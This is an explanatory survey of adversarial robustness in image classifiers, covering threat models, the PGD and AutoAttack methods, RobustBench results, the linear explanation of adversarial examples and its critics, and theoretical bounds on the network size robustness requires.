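# Deep networks' composed nonlinear functions as a route to adversarial robustness

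## What are adversarial examples, and how is robustness to them measured?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives the example of a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint for a person to see. The noise has to be computed for this purpose, since random noise rarely has the same effect.

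Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that imperceptible perturbations to an image could change a network's prediction, and that the altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data. They had expected a network that recognises objects well to be stable under tiny changes, since a tiny change cannot turn one object into another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that simple linear classifiers have the same weakness. They argued that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent a function that resists such changes, because they compose nonlinear functions. Determining whether anyone can design or train such a network requires defining exactly what a network computes and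 what counts as resistance.

### A network as a composed function

A network can be written as f = f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1, where f_1 takes the input x and each later layer takes the output of the one before it. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to every number in the result, so that f_ℓ(z) = σ(W_ℓ z + b_ℓ). A common activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no activation function. If no layer had one, the network would be a single linear map plus a constant, however many layers it contained.

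A network's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the largest number of values produced by any hidden layer (a layer between input and output). But *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) counts only hidden layers, so a network with L layers has depth L − 1 under its definition. A network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent, grows with both width and depth.

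For a task with ten classes, the network outputs ten scores and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Training needs a smoother measure of error, called the loss. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

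The loss depends on the weights θ, the input x and the correct label y, and backpropagation can compute its gradient with respect to either θ or x. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to change the weights and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to x to change the input and raise the loss. Anyone who can train a network therefore already has most of what they need to attack it.

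### Threat models, norms and budgets

Robustness can only be defined with limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a picture of a pig with one of a real airliner. A threat model specifies these limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes it in terms of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any error or to produce a particular wrong class (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the model and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send it inputs and look at the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the old cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

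Capabilities are where the mathematics comes in. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, and the threat model requires its size to be at most ε, the perturbation budget. Two measures of size dominate the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, max |δ_i|.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(Σ δ_i²).

Much of the evidence concerns CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each number takes one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. The standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every number up or down by as much as 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. With up to 17 choices for each number, even this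 small budget permits up to about 10^3,780 versions of a single image.

The usual ℓ2 budget on the same images is 0.5, which lets an attacker change one number by half its range or every number by a little over 2 levels. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 numbers by the full 8 levels has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far outside this budget. Robustness figures for different norms are therefore not comparable.

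Researchers choose these budgets so that the true class stays the same throughout the permitted region, without claiming that real attackers obey them. Someone disguising malware, for instance, needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm limits are artificial but defend them because they make robustness precisely testable, and because a model that fails against tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker.

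Budgets and margins are connected by the function's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose the margin on an image is 2 and can change by at most 10 per unit of ℓ2 distance. Then no perturbation shorter than 0.2 can bring the margin to zero, so none can change the prediction.

### The projected gradient descent attack

The most common way to search for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard. For the ℓ∞ norm, it works as follows.

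1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the network on the current image, compute the loss, and use backpropagation to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the 3,072 input numbers.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry. Where it is positive, raise that number by a fixed step α; where it is negative, lower it by α.
4. Project back into the permitted region: reset any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and do the same for any number outside the valid range of 0 to 1.
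5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the network now gives the wrong class.

Each round computes x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇_x loss(θ, x_t, y))), where Π is the projection. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. A colour value that began at 100 and started the attack at 103 might go to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection would then return it to 108. The method discards the size of the gradient because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any number, so moving every number by the full step makes the perturbation no larger than moving one. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single such step with α = ε.

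A network's measured robustness depends on how many steps the attack takes. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on perturbed images (adversarial training) and then attacked it. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

Researchers commonly report three accuracy figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share it provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

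Robust accuracy, so defined, is an upper bound on the true figure, because a successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial example, while a failed attack may have missed one. PGD climbs a loss surface with many local peaks and may stop on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered closely, which suggests that gradient steps seldom miss a much higher peak. They could not rule out isolated higher peaks. Checking all 10^3,780 candidates is infeasible, and computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for very small networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general.

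A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, and occasionally the two are nearly equal. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a small five-layer network that classifies 32.64% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack and has a certified accuracy of 32.24%, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks that were not trained with certification in mind, certified accuracy is often too far below the true figure to be useful.

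Most claims of robustness rest on attacks, and researchers have often tested their own defences with weak ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed part of the problem to PGD, whose results depend heavily on the step size the user chooses. The cross-entropy loss can also make PGD fail. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its predictions, but it pushes the probability of the predicted class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD stays where it started. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a defence appears robust because it hides useful gradients from the attack. On one published network with 81.30% clean accuracy, an attack using the cross-entropy loss left 79.67% of test images correctly classified, while a broader set of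 attacks left 40.22%.

That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to run without tuning by the user. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that begin with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, a ratio that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The variety mattered on one network, where the cross-entropy attack alone gave a robust accuracy of 89.48% and another attack in the set brought it to zero.

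Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 points, and in 8 it exceeded 30.

### RobustBench and the standard model

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned this test into a public leaderboard. By then there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked. The benchmark fixes the ℓ∞ perturbation budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs, and it assumes a white-box attacker. It excludes models that standard attacks cannot test fairly, namely those that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

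On 2 April 2026, the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ perturbations held 99 models, the newest from 2024. In last place was a network with ordinary training, which had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. For practically every one of the 9,478 test images that this network classifies correctly, AutoAttack found a change of at most 8 levels per number that makes it wrong. Random guessing would score 10%. Measured robust accuracy is usually an upper bound, but a figure of zero cannot be an overestimate. The top model had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was about one point below the standard network's, although *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, reports that the loss of clean accuracy is still substantial across the field, especially on harder datasets.

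Any AutoAttack score above zero needs caution, because AutoAttack is a fixed procedure that a defence may happen to defeat. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes as one constructed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. Adaptive attacks are easy to do badly: in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations, and concluded that the process cannot be automated. RobustBench therefore records the best known result from any attack alongside AutoAttack's own. For example, the second-placed model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, enough for first place, but a modified attack reduced this to 73.10%. RobustBench also flags a model when Square Attack,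 which needs no gradients, succeeds noticeably where the gradient-based attacks failed.

Measuring robustness at a single budget can mislead, since a model that leads at 8/255 may fall behind at 12/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead plot robust accuracy as a curve across all budgets. Their attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction, and these distances determine robust accuracy at every budget. They combined several such attacks and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 models set aside for testing. At the standard budgets, their combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ2 but on only 5 under ℓ∞, where it was weaker by 0.2 points on average. AutoAttack thus remains a sound choice for measuring the ℓ∞ figures that most papers report.

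Robustness rankings can change with the attack's budget and norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved by at least five places. The model that ranked first under ℓ∞ fell into the bottom half under each of the other norms they tried. They acknowledge that their method uses only gradient-based attacks, so it cannot faithfully test a defence that masks gradients.

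## Why might composed nonlinear functions help?

Researchers at first suspected that nonlinearity caused adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described a network's output as a highly nonlinear function of its input, and suggested that adversarial examples lie in improbable pockets scattered densely among ordinary images. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to any real number even though a real number picked at random is practically certain to be irrational. Similarly, a test set might contain no adversarial examples even though every image in it has one nearby.

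A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued nearly the opposite. They blamed the fragility of neural networks on too much linearity and proposed nonlinearity as the remedy. Nonlinearity could help even if they were wrong about the cause.

### Why linear models are fragile

A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x + b. With two classes, the sign of the score determines the prediction. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker who wants to raise the score as far as possible adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, so δ = ε · sign(w). To lower the score, the attacker does the reverse. Either way, the score moves by

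ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The prediction changes if this shift exceeds the score's distance from zero.

With ε and m fixed, the shift grows in proportion to n. Most of the early experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, each with 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. If the average weight has size 0.05 and ε is 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.05 × 784 = 9.8, enough to move a score from 4.9 to −4.9. In logistic regression, a linear model that turns the score s into the probability 1/(1 + e^−s), that would change 99.3% confidence in the right class to 99.3% confidence in the wrong one.

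Random noise has a much smaller effect because most of the changes cancel. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the typical shift is about 0.35, which is 28 times smaller.

A budget of 0.25 would be very large for a colour photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that it was reasonable for MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or background, and people can still read the altered digits. The logistic regression model they trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on digits perturbed with this budget.

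### From linear models to deep networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suspected that a deep network, though nonlinear, behaves almost linearly around any given image, because its designers chose parts that are easy to train. ReLU is linear wherever its output is positive. Maxout, another activation function, returns the largest of several linear functions. Designers also tuned older networks with S-shaped activation functions to keep most values in the nearly straight middle of the curve. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2017) described modern networks as "very (piecewise) linear".

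If that is right, an attack designed for linear models should also work on deep ones. The fast gradient sign method, the one-step relative of PGD, was based on this idea. It treats the gradient of the loss at the image as if it were the weights w. This gives exactly the worst perturbation within the budget for logistic regression, but for a deep network it comes close to the worst only if the loss is nearly linear across the whole permitted region. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier, which is a linear model with one score per class, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked images, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the linear model. On ImageNet, a single step of 0.007 made Google's GoogLeNet classifier label an image of a panda as a gibbon.

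The attack's success is only moderate evidence for the linear explanation, since one step along the gradient can also raise the loss of a strongly curved function. Two other results support the explanation more specifically. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy varied ε along the attack direction, the maxout network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This would not happen if adversarial examples lay in tiny scattered pockets. They also tested a softmax classifier on the maxout network's adversarial examples. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, which suggests that the deep network had learned something close to the linear classifier for the same data.

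### What a hidden layer adds

A classifier that resists small changes should be constant, or nearly so, throughout the permitted region around each training image, but it also has to give different outputs for images of different classes. A linear model cannot do both, because it has the same slope everywhere and so cannot be flat near the training images and steep between them. If its score stays the same when one input number changes slightly, the weight on that number must be zero. If this holds for every input number, all the weights are zero and every image gets the same score.

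A network with a hidden layer can have different slopes in different places. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy based this point on the universal approximation theorem, which Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. Under the theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

Suppose that any two training images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, so that their permitted regions do not touch. Then some continuous function equals +1 throughout the regions around one class's images and −1 throughout the regions around the other's, changing gradually in between. By the theorem, some network stays within 0.5 of this function. That network's output has the correct sign everywhere in those regions, so no permitted change to a training image alters its prediction. The argument covers only the training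 images, not new ones. It also does not show any advantage of depth, since one hidden layer is enough, or how many units the network needs.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in *Deep Learning* (2016) that neural networks can represent functions that "range from nearly linear to nearly locally constant". A network can therefore follow a linear trend in the training data while ignoring small changes around each example. They describe adversarial training as a way of pushing a network towards the locally constant end of this range.

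### A worked example

MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels make it possible to build such a function by hand. Let the first layer apply the following function to every pixel:

φ(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5).

| Pixel value x | ReLU(2x − 0.5) | ReLU(2x − 1.5) | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

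The function φ returns 0 for any pixel up to 0.25 and 1 for any pixel from 0.75 upwards. With a budget of 0.25, an attacker can raise a pixel of 0 to at most 0.25 or lower a pixel of 1 to at least 0.75, and φ erases either change. A linear layer that computes w·φ(x) with the same weights as before is still just as sensitive to changes in its input, but its score on a purely black-and-white image shifts by 0 instead of 9.8.

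Both ReLUs are necessary. The first alone would erase changes to dark pixels but double changes to bright ones. The example shows that a network of piecewise linear parts can resist perturbation if some pieces are flat and lie where the data are.

φ makes the score more sensitive to changes in grey pixels. Between 0.25 and 0.75 its slope is 2, so a change of 0.25 to a pixel of 0.5 becomes a change of 0.5. If 40 of the 784 pixels were mid-grey, the attacker could shift the score by 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 1. That is still far below the plain linear model's 9.8, but an image of only mid-grey pixels would allow a shift of 19.6, twice the linear model's. Larger budgets require a steeper middle section, with a slope of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 at ε = 0.4 and grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5. Beyond that point no defence can work, because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can turn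 every image the same uniform grey.

On a purely black-and-white image, φ also gives an attacker a gradient of zero. Gradient masking can have the same effect, but here the robustness is real because the output is constant across the whole permitted region, as simple arithmetic proves.

Mądry and colleagues found something similar in a network that learned its own weights. They adversarially trained an MNIST network with a budget of ε = 0.3 and found that it used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Followed by a ReLU, such a filter computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x. With α = 1, any pixel with a value below β − ε gives an output of zero whatever the attacker does to it within the budget. The rest of the network received three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

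They then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image, so thresholding the pixels was evidently not enough on its own. They did not establish why, but the worked example suggests that later layers may have magnified whatever change got through at the grey edges of a pen stroke.

This construction does not transfer easily to colour photographs, whose pixels take values across the whole range. With a staircase function, some pixels would fall near the edge of a step, where a tiny change would have a large effect. A network for photographs would have to find its flat regions in combinations of pixels, and nobody knows how to specify those combinations in advance.

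### The first attempts to train for resistance

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried to train a network to learn a function that resists adversarial examples. Their loss weighted the original image equally with a version perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and they recomputed the perturbed version against the current weights throughout training. They also enlarged the maxout network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer.

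Adversarial training reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced the error rate on clean inputs to an average of 0.78% over five runs, compared with 1.14% for the same large network without adversarial training. However, when an attack fooled the network, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Simpler remedies failed. Training with random noise of the same size still left error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed to fool it. In a linear model, the sum of the absolute weights determines the shift, but penalizing that sum in the network's first layer either prevented the network from fitting its training data or gave no benefit.

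The 17.9% figure is a lower bound on the true error, and probably a loose one, because it was measured with the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way with large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. Still, the experiment shows that changing the training objective can make a network much less sensitive in the directions the objective covers.

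### Ease of training and resistance

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tested a more strongly nonlinear model, the radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF unit's output is highest at one point in the input space, its centre, and falls off exponentially with the squared distance from that point, whereas a linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves further in one direction. An RBF network has little confidence in any class when the input is far from all its centres.

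A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST digits altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. On images of random noise, it never assigned any class a probability above 0.5, whereas an ordinary maxout network did so 98.35% of the time. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore called RBF networks resistant. An accuracy of 44.6% under attack is poor by the usual standard of robustness, but low confidence would be useful in a system that could decline to answer.

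RBF networks generalise badly because a digit shifted by a few pixels can be far from every centre. A deep RBF network might combine low confidence on strange inputs with useful learned features. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried several such designs but could not train them. Every model with enough of this nonlinearity to resist perturbation had a high error on its training data.

From this they proposed a tension between ease of optimisation and resistance to adversarial examples. The thresholding function φ shows how this tension could arise. Backpropagation multiplies slopes as it moves back through the layers. If a layer like φ were in the middle of a deep network, any value in one of its flat regions would contribute a slope of zero, and earlier layers would receive no training signal through that path. The flatness that blocks the attacker's gradient with respect to the input would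 also block much of the gradient that training needs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that more powerful optimisation methods would eventually remove the conflict.

Their own results suggest that the conflict is not absolute. The maxout network that adversarial training improved and the MNIST network that learned thresholding filters were both built from easily trained, piecewise linear parts. Training can apparently start with a network that has useful gradients and gradually make it flatter near the data. The deep RBF failures are also weak evidence of a general rule, since they reflect only a few designs and the training methods of 2014.

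### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, rejected the argument from the number of dimensions. The shift εmn grows with n, but so does the score w·x if the pixels and weights keep the same distributions. So their ratio, which determines whether the prediction changes, need not grow.

They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of inputs by 51. A linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits required perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the extra dimensions had not made the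 model more fragile.

Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity is not sufficient for adversarial examples by constructing a problem on which a linear model is robust. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained model gave the left half weights close to 0 and the right half weights close to 1. Its weighted sum is therefore about 0 for a black right half and 5,000 for a white one, and the decision boundary is at 2,500. Changing each pixel by up to ε can move the sum by about 5,000ε, so an attacker needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary. At that point, the right half is midway between black and white.

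Another of their objections is less convincing because it compares models on different datasets. They noted that the perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on ImageNet are imperceptible and look like noise. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had measured both kinds of model on MNIST, where a linear classifier with a light penalty on large weights was about as fragile as two networks with two hidden layers each. The typical change per pixel that reduced training accuracy to zero was 0.062 for the linear classifier and 0.058 and 0.065 for the networks. Heavier penalties raised the linear classifier's figure to 0.10 and then 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 20%.

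That pattern fits the alternative explanation that Tanay and Griffin proposed. Real images vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting a classifier's boundary along a direction in which they hardly vary can bring it very close to every image without changing many predictions. In one of their calculations, the data's variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of predictions. They attributed such tilting to overfitting. When they replaced 5% of the images in their black-and-white problem with pure noise and trained without penalizing large weights, barely visible, noise-like perturbations could fool the linear model. With a suitable penalty, these adversarial examples almost disappeared.

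*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a related account in which the data lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it. Each dimension the space has beyond those of the surface gives an attacker another direction in which to move a point off the surface.

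These objections weaken the claim that linearity alone explains adversarial examples, but not the claim that a network can represent a function that resists them. A function that is constant around every image keeps its boundary away from the data in all directions, including those in which the data hardly vary. But the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist and gives no method for finding them. As Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy acknowledged, standard training does not require a network to resist adversarial examples. Two networks can have the same standard loss on every training image even if one is constant throughout each permitted region and the other gives a wrong answer a short distance from each image.

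## How large must a network be to represent a robust function?

The universal approximation theorem does not establish whether the classes in real datasets are far enough apart for a robust function to exist, how large a network must be to represent one, or whether the network's robustness extends to new images. Even if a robust function exists, representing it may require an impractically large network, and a network that resists every attack on its training images may still fail on others.

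### How far apart the classes are

If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, their permitted regions overlap, and every classifier gets one of the two wrong somewhere in the overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four image datasets. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label.

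| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Perturbation budget ε | Training distance as a multiple of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

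The figures leave out a few faulty training images. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, contains one picture twice, labeled 1 in one copy and 5 in the other. Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class subset of ImageNet, has three pictures that are each labeled both cat and dog. Without these images, the classes are at least three perturbation budgets apart. On CIFAR-10 the smallest distance between classes is 54 levels, and the permitted regions around two images overlap only if the images are less than 16 levels apart.

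This is a fairly weak condition. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is their largest difference in any one colour value, and photographs of different things nearly always differ a lot in at least one. The measurements rule out overlapping classes as the reason networks fail on these datasets, but they don't show that the classes are easy to tell apart.

Separation does guarantee that a robust function exists. Let A and B be the sets of all possible images in two classes that are at least 2r apart, and write dist(x, A) for the distance from x to the nearest member of A. Yang and colleagues define

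f(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / 2r

and predict class A when f is positive. An image in A is at distance 0 from A and at least 2r from B, so f is at least 1 there. Moving x by a distance s changes each of the two distances by at most s, and so changes f by at most s/r. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 1/r, and no move shorter than r can bring f from 1 down to 0. On CIFAR-10, r is 27 levels, so a perturbation of 8 levels lowers f by at most 0.30.

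However, nobody has the complete sets A and B. With only the training images, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification. The measured distances do not guarantee that this works, because a test image may be 0.220 away from every training image of the other classes and further from those of its own.

Yang and colleagues also showed that a standard network can represent a function that is robust on nearly every image in the benchmark. They trained a 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the test images included, using a form of adversarial training, and it classified 99.99% of images correctly under attack. When they trained the same kind of network by the same method without the test images, it classified 41.75% of them correctly under attack. Both figures are upper bounds, but the difference is far too large for weak attacks to explain. The network had enough capacity to be robust on nearly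 all 60,000 images, but training on 50,000 of them did not produce a function that was also robust on the other 10,000.

### Parameters, width and depth

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that for N training points with d inputs each, a ReLU network with about Nd parameters can correctly classify every point and everything within a fixed radius of it, if that radius is less than r/2. For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, Nd is about 154 million. They also proved that the hardest datasets require at least about √(Nd) parameters, or 12,400 for a dataset of this size. Fitting the points without any robustness takes about √N, or 224. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how the required size grows but are poor estimates for any actual network.

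The cost depends heavily on the radius. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, expressed it in terms of ρ, the radius divided by r, for ℓ2 perturbations. When ρ is below 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, the same number as without robustness. On CIFAR-10, however, such a radius is smaller than a change of one level in a single colour value. Once ρ exceeds 1/(5√d), which is 0.0036 here, their construction uses about Nd²ρ⁴ parameters. The hardest datasets need at least about ρ²d², as long as N is larger than d. With the dimensions of CIFAR-10, the two formulas give:

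| Ratio ρ | Parameters that the hardest dataset needs | Parameters that are enough for any dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 million | 47 million |
| 0.3 | 0.85 million | 3.8 billion |
| Close to 1 | 9.4 million | 470 billion |

The standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is about 0.3 times r, although these formulas apply to the ℓ2 norm. At that ratio, the two columns differ by a factor of more than 4,000, so the true requirement is still quite uncertain. Part of the difference from Li's 154 million arises because Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, whereas Li and colleagues count only the nonzero ones.

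Much of the lower bound comes from the first hidden layer, which needs a width of at least ρ² × min(N − 1, d) for some datasets. At ρ = 0.3 and d = 3,072, that is about 277 units. If the first layer has fewer units than inputs, moving the image in some directions leaves every unit unchanged. When two images of different classes differ mainly in those directions, small perturbations can remove the rest of the difference, and no later layer can then tell the images apart.

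Earlier in 2025, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a width proportional to log N is necessary and sufficient to keep the radius from shrinking as the dataset grows. This is consistent with the above because the radius they can guarantee shrinks as d grows. For 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions, their formula for a network of width 28 gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.2% of the distance between classes, while the standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 15% of the corresponding ℓ∞ distance. For larger radii they use a width of d + 6, which is enough for any radius below r.

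Narrow networks also have to be extremely deep. The construction with width k has depth of order Nk log k, which is several million layers in this example. With 50,000 points, the constants in the matching impossibility result rule out only networks of width 1 or 2. These theorems establish that depth can replace much of the width when the radius is small, but they give no reason to expect that a deep, narrow network of practical size would be robust on photographs.

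### The law of robustness

Instead of fixing a radius, one can ask how smooth a network of a given size can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a function with p parameters fits N noisy training examples closely enough, its Lipschitz constant L is, with high probability, at least of order

√(Nd/p).

The theorem assumes that the labels contain random noise and that the function fits them with a squared error below the variance of that noise, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Without noise, a small, smooth function might fit the data perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the weights are not extremely large, since a single weight of unlimited precision could encode an entire function.

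The data distribution must also satisfy isoperimetry, or be a mixture of distributions that do. Under isoperimetry, any smooth function of high-dimensional data stays very close to its average on almost all the data. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres and cubes have this property.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are randomly +1 or −1, and take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Because the function is nearly constant on most of the data, it can be close to +1 often or close to −1 often, but not both. For at least one label, the probability that the function is close to that label at a random point is at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the N points carry that label, so the chance of fitting them all is roughly exp(−Nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to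 fit only if p is at least about Nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

For CIFAR-10, again without constant and logarithmic factors, the law gives:

| Parameters p | Lower bound on L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
| 15 million | 3.2 |
| 154 million | 1 |

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about Nd parameters are enough to fit typical data of this kind with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Their construction is much like the radial basis function networks that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tried. It places a smooth bump around each training point, with a height equal to the point's label, and is zero everywhere else, so it is no use for classifying new images.

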